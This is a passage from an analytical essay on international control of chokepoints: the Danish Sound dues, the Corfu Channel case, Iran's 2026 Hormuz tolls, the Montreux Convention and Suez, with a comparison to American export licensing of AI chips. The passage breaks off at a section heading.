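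Denmark was in a poor position to resist. The dues still supplied about an eighth of state income, but they hurt Copenhagen's own merchants. If American ships sailed through without paying, others would want to do the same. In March 1857 Denmark and the main European shipping nations signed the Copenhagen Convention, which abolished the dues in return for a single payment of 33.5 million rigsdaler. Britain and Russia each paid about a third. The United States made a separate treaty that year and paid about $393,000.

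Denmark gave up the right to stop ships as well as to tax them. It kept the duty to maintain the lights and buoys and to supervise the pilots, whom captains were free to hire or not. The settlement let ships through without deciding whether the dues had ever been rightful, so Britain could regard its payment as the price of peace and Denmark as compensation for lost property.

### Free passage and paid services

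In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. The court ruled in 1949 that in peacetime a state may send its ships, even warships, through a strait used for international navigation between two parts of the high seas. The state doesn't need the coastal state's permission as long as the passage is innocent, meaning that it doesn't threaten the coastal state. The court also found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships, so Albania owed Britain compensation.

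The court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence. Britain was right that the strait should be safe and open, but it had no authority to police Albania's waters. A court can't always enforce its rulings, though. Albania refused to pay, and the two countries settled only in the 1990s.

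The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea created a broader right called transit passage, which lets any ship go through an international strait without the coastal state's permission, provided that it keeps moving. The coastal state may make rules to prevent collisions and pollution, but it may not discriminate between foreign ships or suspend their passage. It must submit any new shipping lanes to the International Maritime Organization before imposing them.

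The convention also bars a coastal state from charging a foreign ship merely for passing through its territorial sea. The state may charge for a specific service to the ship, such as a tow, if it offers every ship the same terms. Canal operators can charge for passage because someone has to dig and dredge the canal. A few natural straits also have their own older treaties, including the Danish straits and the Turkish straits, which the Montreux Convention covers.

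### Hormuz in 2026

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. It is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and each coastal state may claim 12 nautical miles of territorial sea, so there are no international waters between them at that point.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched an air war against Iran. Within hours, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were warning ships by radio that none could pass. They attacked merchant ships and laid mines, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero.

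Iran then began to let some ships through. On 9 March it offered safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors. In mid-March the Guards started sending ships along the Iranian coast, where they checked each one's nationality, owner, cargo and crew, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Confirms Strait of Hormuz Tolls Now Operational* (2026). Iran was also asking some of these ships for as much as $2 million a voyage. In late March, unnamed people familiar with the payments said that the charges were ad hoc and the currency was unclear, according to Rigzone's *Iran Charges Some Ships Hormuz Transit Fees* (2026).

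After an April ceasefire, the toll became more regular. Kurdistan24's *Fees for the Strait* (2026) put it at up to $2 million a ship, or cryptocurrency worth $1 per barrel of oil. The two figures match for a supertanker, which carries about two million barrels. With oil at around $100 a barrel, Iran was charging about 1% of the cargo's value, the lowest rate in the Danish range of 1567.

On 5 May Iran created the Persian Gulf Strait Authority to issue permits. It said swindlers had been selling shipowners fake permits. Ships now had to get the authority's permission and pay before sailing, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran creates agency to collect Strait of Hormuz tolls, shipping journal says* (2026). The application form had more than 40 questions, but Iran had published neither a tariff nor a list of the countries that had to pay, as Mint's *Iran enforces toll in Strait of Hormuz* pointed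 out. Danish customs officers at the Sound asked ships for similar information, but they had a tariff.

The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran's ports from 13 April, stopping ships on their way to or from them. On 1 May the US Treasury warned shipping companies that paying Iran could expose them to sanctions, though ships whose owners refused to pay might still be attacked.

The blockade ended in June, when the two governments signed a preliminary deal to end the war, but they still disagreed about tolls. The United States and six Gulf states rejected them in a joint statement. MarineLink's *Iran Reasserts Right to Control Hormuz Shipping After Vessel Attack* (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister's reply that nobody could guarantee safe passage under arrangements that ignored Iran's role as a coastal state. An Iranian ambassador then announced fees with discounts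 for countries that had supported Iran, according to Israel National News' *Tehran asserts Hormuz transit fees while offering breaks to 'friendly' states* (2026).

The deal collapsed in July after more attacks on ships. On 11 July Iran declared the strait closed until "the end of US interference in this region", while the United States demanded toll-free passage, according to The Straits Times' *Iran declares Strait of Hormuz closed as ‘unauthorised’ vessel hit* (2026). Two days later President Trump announced that the blockade would resume and that other commercial ships would pay a 20% transit fee, as Frontado's *Trump to restore Iran blockade, charge fees for Strait of Hormuz shipping* (2026) reports. If he meant 20% of the cargo's value, a supertanker carrying $200 million of oil would owe $40 million, twenty times what Iran was asking. The announcement badly damaged the American claim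 to be defending free passage on principle.

Other governments had few ways to enforce the law. In May, Mint listed a UN Security Council resolution against the tolls as one possible response. But Russia or China could veto such a resolution, and the United States could veto one that also condemned its blockade. Because Iran never ratified the 1982 convention, other states also can't use the convention's compulsory procedures against it.

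In August an Iranian parliamentary commission approved charges for "maritime services" to ships from "authorised" countries, but the full parliament had yet to vote, according to Czuleger's *Can Iran Toll the Strait of Hormuz?* (2026). AsiaOne's *Iran threatens 45 tankers with fines, confiscation in Hormuz escalation* (2026) reported that Iran also blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules and threatened them with fines, detention and confiscation of their cargoes. In October an adviser to the Guards' commander said Iran would soon close the southern route along Oman's coast, which it considers illegal, according to Al-Monitor's *Iranian official says 'illegal routes' in Strait of Hormuz to soon be* (2026).

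By the start of December, neither side had won control. Iran was still requiring permits, and the United States was escorting ships along the southern route. Seventeen tankers had been struck in the strait since early November, according to monitors cited in IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. Iran attributed some of the explosions to mines, but no official body had confirmed this.

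Nobody knows exactly how many ships are getting through. Trackers that rely on ships' own signals showed about 6% of normal traffic at the end of November, but many escorted ships switch their signals off. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026) cites an estimate by United Against Nuclear Iran, an advocacy group, of about 28 crossings a day by such ships. Adding the five or six visible crossings brings the total to roughly 40% of normal. A British naval agency's estimate is similar, at about 35% of pre-war levels. By late November the International Maritime Organization had counted 25 seafarers killed in the region since the war began.

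Iran has offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States ends the blockade, lifts oil sanctions, unfreezes Iranian assets and stops the war on all fronts, according to The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’*. Iranian consumer prices had risen almost 86% in a year. Iran also says it has an understanding with Oman on managing the strait, but the terms are unclear and Iran still wants permanent fees, according to ynet's *שותים קפה מול ספינה שעולה באש*.

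### Iran's legal case

Iran's case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. It signed the 1982 convention but never ratified it, and declared on signing that only states that joined could claim transit passage. The United States hasn't joined either. In Iran's view, foreign ships have only the older right of innocent passage, which lets a coastal state regulate them more closely. Most states reply that transit passage has become customary law, which binds countries whether or not they ratified the treaty. Iran can answer that it objected while the custom was forming, and international law sometimes exempts a state that objects persistently.

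But winning this argument would not give Iran a right to charge tolls, because the rules on innocent passage ban charging for passage alone. An earlier treaty, from 1958, contained the same ban. India's government said in March that nobody may levy a fee for using the strait, Rigzone reported.

That explains why the label matters so much to Iran. *No tolls, just fees?*, by Stephen N R, describes the legal debate over Iran's plan to charge "fees, not tolls". Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster, also presented the payments as part of a maritime services plan in *Ships paying up to $2 million under new maritime services plan* (2026). But a service fee has to be the same for every ship, and discounts for friendly countries break that rule. Iranian officials also told negotiators that the money could help rebuild the country after the war, according to Kurdistan24. Iran may well have a claim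 to reparations from the countries that bombed it, but not from the owners of a Kuwaiti tanker.

Iran's best argument is that it is at war, and that the United States and Israel started the fighting. The Corfu Channel judgment concerned peacetime. In an armed conflict, a coastal state may attack enemy ships in a strait, and neutral ships helping the enemy, if the attack is necessary and proportionate. It may also search neutral ships for weapons. These rules would justify many of the checks along the Iranian coast, but not firing on a neutral tanker for taking a route without an Iranian permit. They also do not cover charging ships a fee per barrel.

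The American blockade has to meet the same standards. Blockading an enemy's ports is a recognised method of war, and this blockade is less sweeping than closing the strait to everyone because it applies only to ships trading with Iran, though it still hurts ordinary Iranians. The 20% fee has no such defence, since the United States isn't even a coastal state there.

### Fees, safety rules and extortion

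In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed telling a service from extortion by asking whether the buyer would be worse off if the seller didn't exist. A ship's captain would be worse off without pilots to hire, but a shopkeeper who pays a gangster not to burn down the shop would be better off without the gangster.

Denmark's dues combined the two. Without the Danish crown, ships would have had no lights or buoys, but they would also have faced no guns. Denmark could therefore justify a modest charge for the lights, and the 1857 settlement kept the lights and buoys, which Pierce had been willing to pay for.

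Iran mostly sells ships protection from its own attacks. The danger in the strait comes largely from Iranian missiles, boats and mines, and a permit hasn't always removed it. In April Iranian gunboats fired on an Indian tanker that had received clearance, and Iranian forces attacked and seized a container ship that they had earlier allowed to cross. The proposed joint fee with Oman could raise far more than buoys would cost. According to Dayanand, in *Hormuz transit fee could add a new cost to global oil trade*, it could bring in $6.8 billion a year.

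The American escorts are harder to classify. They protect ships from real Iranian attacks, but those attacks followed a war the United States helped to start. If the United States charged for the escorts, it would be selling protection from a danger it had helped to create.

A ship meets a safety rule by how it sails, not by paying a fee. A rule that tankers must keep to separate lanes applies equally to friendly and enemy tankers, and a ship that obeys it gets through. Expelling an ambassador does nothing to prevent collisions between tankers. Iran has also added 26 service ships, including tugs, to its list of banned vessels, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran Is Now Attacking the Fleet of Tugboats Keeping Hormuz Open*. Tugs put out fires and salvage wrecks, so a coastal state that cared mainly about safety would want more of them.

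Iran's system therefore fails the test of safety purpose, except for the wartime searches, and its discounts fail the test of equal application. Only Iranian institutions have authorised the system, apart from whatever Oman has agreed to, and several of the states that depend most on the strait have rejected the tolls. A blacklisted shipowner cannot appeal to an independent tribunal whose rulings bind Iran. The main pressure on Iran comes from American warships, which are a poor substitute for accountability because the United States is judging its own enemy.

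### Where chips differ from straits

A state that closes the Strait of Hormuz takes away a natural route that ships would otherwise have had, whereas a company that refuses to sell an AI chip withholds something that wouldn't exist without the company and its suppliers. Buyers would be worse off if Nvidia or TSMC disappeared, so by Nozick's test an ordinary refusal to sell isn't extortion, even if it is unfair or foolish.

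The law also differs, because no general right or treaty lets a buyer demand chips as a ship can demand passage. Trade agreements limit export bans between their members, but they have wide exceptions for national security. A Chinese developer that can't buy an accelerator may have a good complaint about discrimination, but it can't simply rely on the Corfu Channel judgment, which concerned passage through straits.

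These differences protect chipmakers better than they protect the governments that control exports. The American government doesn't make accelerators, though public research money and stable laws helped the industry grow. When it takes a share of the revenue from chips licensed for sale to China, it is charging for permission, much as Denmark did.

The builder's defence also gets weaker once a customer depends on continuing access. A chip company that declines a new order leaves the buyer with the chips it already has. If the company threatened to remotely disable chips it had already sold unless the buyer paid again, it would be much closer to Denmark collecting tolls under the guns at Helsingør. A cloud provider or model developer is somewhere in between. It has to keep supplying electricity and maintenance, so it can fairly ask for continued payment, but a hospital that has built its work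 around a hosted model can't switch as easily as it could before signing up.

The Danish buyout worked because Denmark mainly wanted money and the shipping nations had plenty. A government that withholds chips to prevent a dangerous training run shouldn't accept a similar settlement, since payment wouldn't make the run any safer. If it did accept, it would be hard to believe that danger was its reason for withholding the chips.

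## Passages held under treaty: the Turkish Straits and the Suez Canal

The shipping nations paid Denmark to give up its power over the Sound. At the Turkish Straits and the Suez Canal, other governments eventually accepted one state's control of each passage and relied on written rules to restrain it. Such a state is a custodian, which controls the passage on terms that others can read and hold it to. Turkey took on this role in 1936, and Egypt did so in 1957, after a war that had blocked the canal for months.

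### The commission that couldn't defend the straits

The Turkish Straits are the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, with the Sea of Marmara between them. They are the only sea route from the Mediterranean to the Black Sea, and the Bosphorus runs through Istanbul. Whoever controls them can shut Russia's Black Sea fleet in, or let a foreign fleet through to attack it.

After the First World War, the victors didn't want Turkey to control the straits alone. The Lausanne settlement of 1923 left the straits under Turkish sovereignty but barred Turkey's army from their shores and opened them to merchant ships and warships. An International Straits Commission, under the League of Nations (the forerunner of the United Nations), supervised the arrangement. A Turk chaired it, and the other members came from the great powers and the countries around the Black Sea. The commission had no forces of its own.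 If anyone attacked the straits, the signatories, or at least Britain, France, Italy and Japan, were supposed to defend them by whatever means the League's Council chose.

By the mid-1930s, two of the four named guarantors, Japan and Italy, had become the kind of state that Turkey needed protection from. Japan had left the League, and Italy had invaded Ethiopia and fortified islands close to the Turkish coast. Turkey complained that the collective guarantee was too slow and that the treaty made no provision for Turkey's own defence. It had already begun secretly refortifying the shores, in breach of the treaty. But it also asked the other signatories for a new treaty, whereas Germany had just marched troops into the demilitarised Rhineland without seeking anyone's agreement.

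The commission did better than most chokepoint holders on authorisation, since many of the states that used the straits had a seat on it. It was also hard for any one member to abuse. But it depended on distant governments to act in an emergency, and Turkey no longer believed they would.

### What Turkey may decide under Montreux

On 20 July 1936 Turkey and nine other states, including the Soviet Union, Britain and France, signed a new convention at Montreux, Switzerland. It gave the commission's functions to Turkey and let Turkey rearm the shores at once. In exchange, Turkey accepted limits that depend on whether there is a war and whether Turkey is in it. The table is based on the text in the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (2019).

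| Situation | Merchant ships | Foreign warships |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | Free passage under any flag, with any cargo | Passage after notice, within size limits |
| War, with Turkey neutral | Same as in peace | No passage for the states at war, except ships returning to base; others as in peace |
| Turkey believes war is imminent | Free passage, but by day and on a route Turkey sets | Turkey decides |
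| Turkey at war | Free passage by day on a set route, except for enemy ships and those helping the enemy | Turkey decides |

Turkey may charge merchant ships in transit for health inspections, lights and rescue services, at rates that an annex to the convention fixes per ton. The rates may not exceed what the services cost plus a reasonable reserve, and any discount must apply to ships of every flag. Denmark's tax on the value of the cargo would have broken these rules, and so would Iran's discounts for friendly countries.

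The rules for warships are tighter. A government normally has to give Turkey eight days' notice, with the ships' names, types and destination. The convention calls fifteen days' notice "desirable" for states without a Black Sea coast, though many summaries describe it as a requirement. Foreign warships passing through at the same time may not number more than nine or exceed 15,000 tons in total, except that a Black Sea state may send through a battleship over that tonnage with at most two destroyers as escort. States without a Black Sea coast may together keep at most 30,000 tons of warships in the Black Sea, and no one state may have more than two thirds of that. The ceiling can rise to 45,000 tons if the largest Black Sea fleet grows. Each outside warship must leave within 21 days.

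A British frigate therefore has to leave the Black Sea after three weeks, while a Russian one can stay indefinitely. The usual defence is that the coastal states are within range of any fleet in the Black Sea and outsiders aren't. This defence is based on danger, so it partly meets the test of equal application, but the Soviet Union also got these terms by bargaining hard.

Article 21 gives Turkey its widest discretion when it thinks war is coming. It may then admit or refuse warships as it likes, as if it were already at war. It must notify the other parties, and it promised to stop if two thirds of the League of Nations' Council and most of the convention's signatories found its measures unjustified. This gave other states an appeal to a body that Turkey did not control. The League dissolved in 1946 and the convention names no successor, so this check has been unusable ever since.

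Turkey's reporting duties don't depend on the League in the same way. Turkey must tell the other parties about each foreign naval force that plans to pass, and must send them a yearly report on traffic. These duties make favouritism much harder to hide, though they don't let anyone overrule Turkey.

### The closure of 2022

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Turkey treated it as a war, although Russia called it a "special military operation". Turkey applied Article 19, which closes the straits to warships of the states at war. Главком's *Туреччина 90 років не пускає НАТО в Чорне море*, relaying a Deutsche Welle report, quotes Thomas de Waal of the think tank Carnegie Europe, who considers the decision critical to Ukraine's survival. He estimates that it kept up to 30 Russian ships out of the Black Sea.

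The same article has also hurt Ukraine. Britain gave it two minehunters in 2024, but Turkey classed them as warships and refused them passage, so they are still in Portsmouth. *Regarding the 90th Anniversary of the Signing of the Convention* (2026), by Türkiye's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claims that Turkey has applied the convention impartially for ninety years. The refusal is better evidence of impartiality than that claim, because Turkey supports Ukraine and is a NATO ally of Britain. *Турция опровергла открытие черноморских проливов для военных кораблей* (2026), by the Russian broadcaster TV Centre, reports that a spokesman for Turkey's ruling party said some allied states had pressed Turkey to change its position on the straits. Both the spokesman and the broadcaster have reasons to tell that story, but it is consistent with Turkey's refusal to admit the minehunters.

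On 28 October 2026 the Turkish defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said that the restrictions on warships would stay until the war ends, according to UA.News' *Turkey will keep the straits closed to military vessels until the war*. He credited them with stopping the war from spreading across the region. But the Black Sea is still unsafe for trade. Attackers had hit more than 570 ships there since the start of the year and killed at least 40 sailors, according to LB.ua's *Туреччина зберігатиме обмеження на прохід військових кораблів* (2026). Ukraine made up for its lack of a large navy with drones, which the negotiators of 1936 did not foresee.

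These attacks have also tested the promise of free passage for merchant ships. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Turkey had restricted commercial traffic into the Black Sea. According to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ensures smooth passage to Black Sea amid Russia-Ukraine war*, two Turkish officials told Reuters, without giving details, that "temporary measures" were in place but passage remained clear under the convention. Turkey may have had good safety reasons. But as a neutral it owes merchant ships the same freedom as in peacetime, and shipowners can't tell whether an unexplained measure complies with the convention.

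### A canal open to everyone except when Britain objected

European statesmen wanted similar rules for a canal at Suez before anyone had dug it, because they feared that one great power would control the route and impose unequal terms on everybody else. In the 1840s the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, proposed a treaty to neutralise the canal, modelled on an earlier agreement about the Turkish Straits. Naked Science's *Историк показал, как Суэцкий и Панамский каналы начали менять мировую политику* (2026) describes the episode, drawing on research by the historian Miroslav Šedivý.

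The Suez Canal opened in 1869 under a company with mainly French and Egyptian shareholders. Britain bought the Egyptian ruler's shares in 1875 and occupied the country in 1882. In 1888 Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and six other powers signed the Constantinople Convention. Under Article I, the canal would always be "free and open, in time of war as in time of peace" to merchant ships and warships of every flag ("The World and Japan" Database, *Convention Respecting the Free Navigation of the Suez Maritime Canal*). The convention banned blockades of the canal. Warships from opposing sides could use it, but had to leave port at least 24 hours apart.

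In wartime, Suez was meant to stay open to both sides' warships, whereas the Turkish Straits close to both. Either rule prevents the country controlling the passage from favouring one side. An open canal can also help an aggressor, as in 1935, when Britain let Italian troopships through Suez to invade Ethiopia. Closing the canal would have broken the convention, though Britain's fear of war with Italy probably mattered at least as much.

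The convention's promise of free passage was clear, but nobody was in a position to make Britain, which actually controlled the canal, keep it. According to *Constantinople Convention, 1888*, the signatories' agents in Egypt had to meet once a year, and any three of them could call a meeting if they saw a threat to passage. They could then warn the Egyptian government, which was supposed to protect the canal and ask the Ottoman Empire for help if it couldn't. But British troops were occupying Egypt, and Britain had reserved its freedom of action for as long as the occupation lasted. This reservation kept the convention from taking practical effect until 1904, according to Al Jazeera's *اتفاقية القسطنطينية الخاصة بحرية الملاحة في قناة السويس* (2022). Britain kept enemy ships out of the canal in both world wars.

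### Nationalisation and the users' association

The Suez Canal Company's concession was due to end in 1968. In 1910 the company sought a forty-year extension in confidential talks with the Egyptian government, which Britain's representative coordinated. Al Jazeera's *الرحلة التاريخية لتأميم قناة السويس* (2026) traces the demand that the canal be Egyptian back to the successful campaign against that extension. President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company on 26 July 1956, a week after the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan. He planned to use the canal's tolls to pay for the dam instead.

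Western governments conceded that a state may nationalise ordinary assets. But a joint statement in the European history archive CVCE (2001) described Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal Company as the seizure of an "international agency" responsible for running the canal. A statement in the Egyptian Mission to the United Nations' *Middle East* file replied that the company had always been Egyptian, and that nationalising it changed none of Egypt's international commitments.

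France argued that the company's concession and the 1888 convention formed a single system, which only a new international agreement could change. The convention's preamble gives this some support, because the signatories wrote that they wanted to complete the arrangements in an Ottoman decree of 1866 that had confirmed the concession. But Article XIV is hard to reconcile with France's argument, because it provides that the convention's obligations will outlast the concession. The signatories had therefore planned for a canal without the company. Egypt had the better legal argument, at least about who could run the canal, though the users reasonably worried about what Nasser might do with it.

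Their answer was the Suez Canal Users' Association. Twenty-two states met in London in August 1956, and eighteen of them returned in September to draw up its founding declaration, which fifteen had accepted by 1 October. According to *Verklaring nopens de oprichting van een Vereniging van gebruikers van het Suezkanaal* (1957), published in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, an administrator would make arrangements with shipping companies, under an executive group of seven states that decided by majority vote. The association would help its members' ships through the canal and collect dues until there was a settlement. It would also study how its members could depend less on the canal.

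But Egypt ran the canal and had not agreed to any of this. The association could organise the customers but couldn't get a ship through without Egypt's cooperation. Egypt also showed that it could manage without the old company. Its delegate later said that a record number of ships had passed through between the nationalisation and the invasion (UN Security Council, *776th Meeting*, 1957).

A compromise was within reach in October, when the Security Council unanimously adopted six principles for a settlement, with Egypt's agreement. Under the United Nations text, ships would pass without discrimination, other states would respect Egypt's sovereignty, and the canal would be run independently of any country's politics. Egypt and the users would agree on tolls, with a fair share going to improvements, and arbitrators would settle the company's claims. The Council did not settle how to apply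 these principles.

On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt under a secret plan with Britain and France. Britain and France then presented themselves as peacemakers, ordered both armies away from the canal and attacked when Egypt refused. The invaders said they were protecting the canal, but Egypt sank 47 ships to block it, and it did not reopen until 24 April 1957, about six months later, as Wilson (2026) recounts in *On this day*. Pressure from the United States and the United Nations made Britain and France withdraw in December, and Israel by the following March.

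### Egypt binds itself

Egypt came out of the crisis in control of the canal, yet on the day the canal reopened, Egypt issued a declaration promising to keep the 1888 convention and to limit its own power. An autonomous authority would run the canal and put 25% of its gross receipts into a development fund. Egypt would not raise tolls by more than 1% in any twelve months, or about 10% in a decade, without negotiating, and if the talks failed, arbitrators would decide.

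A shipowner who thought the canal authority was discriminating against him would first complain to it. If that didn't work, either side could take the dispute to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and a third by both. Under an Egyptian draft in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, the president of the International Court of Justice would pick the third if the two sides couldn't agree, and the arbitrators' decision would be binding. The final declaration kept both provisions. Egypt's delegate pointed out that users had no such legal rights under the old company.

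The United States still wasn't satisfied. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt* sets out its proposed amendments, which would have had Egypt work out further dispute procedures with the users' representatives. In the declaration, Egypt said only that it "would welcome and encourage" cooperation with shipping and trade. The American delegate told the Security Council that without organised cooperation there was no assurance that Egypt would respect the six principles. His government would go along provisionally, and American ships would pay their tolls under protest. The New Zealand Government expressed the users' fear when it called for a canal "free from the workings of personal caprice and national ambition".

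France objected that Egypt couldn't replace an international agreement with a promise it had written alone. Egypt had registered the declaration with the United Nations as an international instrument, but a UN note, *Registration of the Egyptian Declaration on the Suez Canal*, explains that the Secretariat simply accepts the registering state's view of what its document is. Egypt made a stronger commitment in July, when its foreign minister accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes between parties to the 1888 convention about its meaning (Fawzi, 1957). The following year Egypt agreed to compensate the company's shareholders. Ships kept using the canal, and the protests faded.

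### The ships Egypt kept out

Egypt's treatment of Israel complicates this success story. Egypt had been stopping Israeli ships, and some cargoes bound for Israel, since the 1948 war. The Security Council told it to stop in 1951, in a resolution quoted in a later United Nations document, but Egypt continued. In May 1957, three weeks after the declaration, Nasser's spokesman announced that no ship under the Israeli flag would pass, according to COJS's *May 17, 1957 Suez Canal Crisis*.

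He cited self-defence and Article X of the 1888 convention, which allows measures for the defence of Egypt, but the wording doesn't cover the exclusion. Article X exempts such measures from four other articles, but not from Article I, which promises passage to every flag. Article XI adds that defence measures must not interfere with the free use of the canal. Egypt could reply that Britain had excluded its own enemies for years under the same convention, and that Israel had invaded only months before. This makes Egypt's exclusion easier to understand, but Britain's exclusions had also breached the convention.

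The United States kept insisting on passage for all nations. According to COJS's *June 28, 1957 Suez Canal Crisis*, it relied on the 1951 resolution and argued that neither Egypt nor Israel could claim to be actively at war, because they had signed an armistice. The fighting of 1956 weakened that argument. An impartial court could have dealt with the question, but Egypt's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction did not cover Israel or the United States, because neither was a party to the 1888 convention. Signatories that accepted the court's jurisdiction could have tried to bring a case on principle, but none did. Egypt's own courts did hear such disputes. *The Fedala* (1961) reports one from March 1957, about goods for Israel that Egypt had seized under Article X.

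The war of 1967 closed the canal to everyone until 1975. Israeli ships were allowed through from 1979, because Egypt and Israel had made peace. Egypt therefore failed the test of equal application for more than twenty years, while most shipping nations, whose own ships were getting through, found its management of the canal acceptable. A holder can satisfy nearly every user and still be unable to justify excluding one, which is a reason to give standing to excluded users as well as to the states that signed the rules.

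### Did the rules matter, or the balance of power?

Written limits can make a single holder easier to accept because they give other states less reason to take the chokepoint away. Even when relations are poor, Russia knows what Turkey will do if Russia is at war with another state. A shipping company that can take a toll increase to arbitration doesn't need its government to use force. The limits also help the holder, because if each refusal were a free choice, allies would take it as an insult and enemies would see it as something to bargain over next time. Turkey could turn away Britain's minehunters by citing an article that had also kept out Russian warships.

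A sceptic would say that military power, rather than the treaties, upheld these arrangements. In 1939 Stalin complained that a small state with British backing held a great state "by the throat". After the Second World War the Soviet Union demanded bases and joint control of the straits, although Montreux gave it no right to either, and Turkey refused with growing American support. Turkey has also bent the rules for its powerful neighbour. It maintains that aircraft carriers may not pass, but it let Soviet ones through after the Soviet Union labelled them "aircraft-carrying cruisers". Egypt could write its declaration on the Suez Canal because the United States had forced the invaders out.

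The sceptic is right that power explains who ended up holding each passage. No treaty clause would have saved Turkey from a Soviet attack, and the Straits Commission shows that good rules fail when nobody at the chokepoint can defend it. But power explains the terms less well. Egypt had won by April 1957 and could have offered much less than arbitration and a cap on tolls. It presumably wanted to win back shipowners, who had just seen the canal close for six months. Weak users can sometimes get a strong holder to accept limits if the holder needs their business.

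It's impossible to tell from the minehunter case whether Turkey would obey a rule that hurt its interests. Главком reports that Daria Isachenko, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, told Deutsche Welle that Turkey would rather NATO stayed out of the Black Sea. Montreux lets Turkey limit both sides' navies there, so Turkey gives up little by obeying it. The convention survives partly because governments fear what might replace it. The experts in the same report think nobody dares to reopen it, because every clause would then be up for negotiation with Russia.

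A government that controls chips could bind itself to a published threshold and an outside appeals panel, as the invented pump company Valmer could, with or without one of the proposed AI treaties. The panel would need a named successor in case it was dissolved, as the League of Nations was, and the threshold would need regular revision. In 1936 tonnage was a fair measure of what a navy could do, just as the amount of compute is a rough measure of what an AI model can do today. Tonnage is now a poor measure of what sea drones can do, because they weigh almost nothing, and those launched from the Black Sea coast never enter the straits. The parties to the Montreux Convention can propose changes every five years, but a conference can adopt them only unanimously, except for changes to the tonnage limits. Any new rule on drones would therefore need Russia's vote.

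## American licences over chips and rented computing, 2022 to 2026

The United States has controlled advanced AI chips since 2022 under rules that it writes alone and rewrites almost every year, whereas Turkey and Egypt published the terms on which they would control their waterways. It has used these rules to refuse sales to China, and later to permit some in return for a share of the proceeds. Since November 2026 it has also used them to decide whom a data centre in Malaysia may serve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules and grants or refuses the export licences that companies need to send controlled items abroad.

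### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan, and many of them go to Asian customers without entering the United States. American export law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC depends on machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and chip designers mostly use American design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced chip.

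Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an accelerator and pays TSMC to make it for a data centre in China. Neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States, but TSMC needs a licence from BIS if the chip is fast enough to be on the American control list. If TSMC ships the chip without one, the United States can fine it or cut off the machines, spare parts and software its factories need. A covered chip remains under American jurisdiction even after somebody builds it into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

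TSMC bought many of its chipmaking machines before October 2022, when BIS first applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced AI chips bound for China. A seller can reasonably set conditions on how a buyer uses a machine, but TSMC can't have agreed to this one when it bought those. It complies largely because it will need more machines. In May 2025 BIS extended the same logic, warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law because Huawei had probably needed American technology to get them made.

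### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. American officials said they wanted to cut off China's supply of the chips that supported its military modernisation, surveillance and broader economy, according to *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* by Bradford, Li and Waxman.

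The original limits combined a chip's processing speed with the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped connection speed from the test (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

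Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. Nvidia could still sell to China, but its customers there got a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

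The Biden administration's last and most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, would have had almost unrestricted access.
- China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau, would have been refused almost everything.
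- Everybody else, well over a hundred countries, would have had a quota. The standard one was 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s.

The middle tier included Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil. It also included several members of the European Union, so a data centre in Lisbon would have counted against a quota but one in Madrid would not.

Companies in the middle tier could get more chips by meeting security requirements. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those willing to accept safety and security measures. It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the largest models. Of all the American measures, this one came closest to offering access in return for good behaviour, but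 its requirements were mostly about preventing theft and smuggling, so a company could have met them and still trained a model recklessly.

Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners and allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But BIS left the text in its regulations for another eighteen months, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

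### Paying for permission

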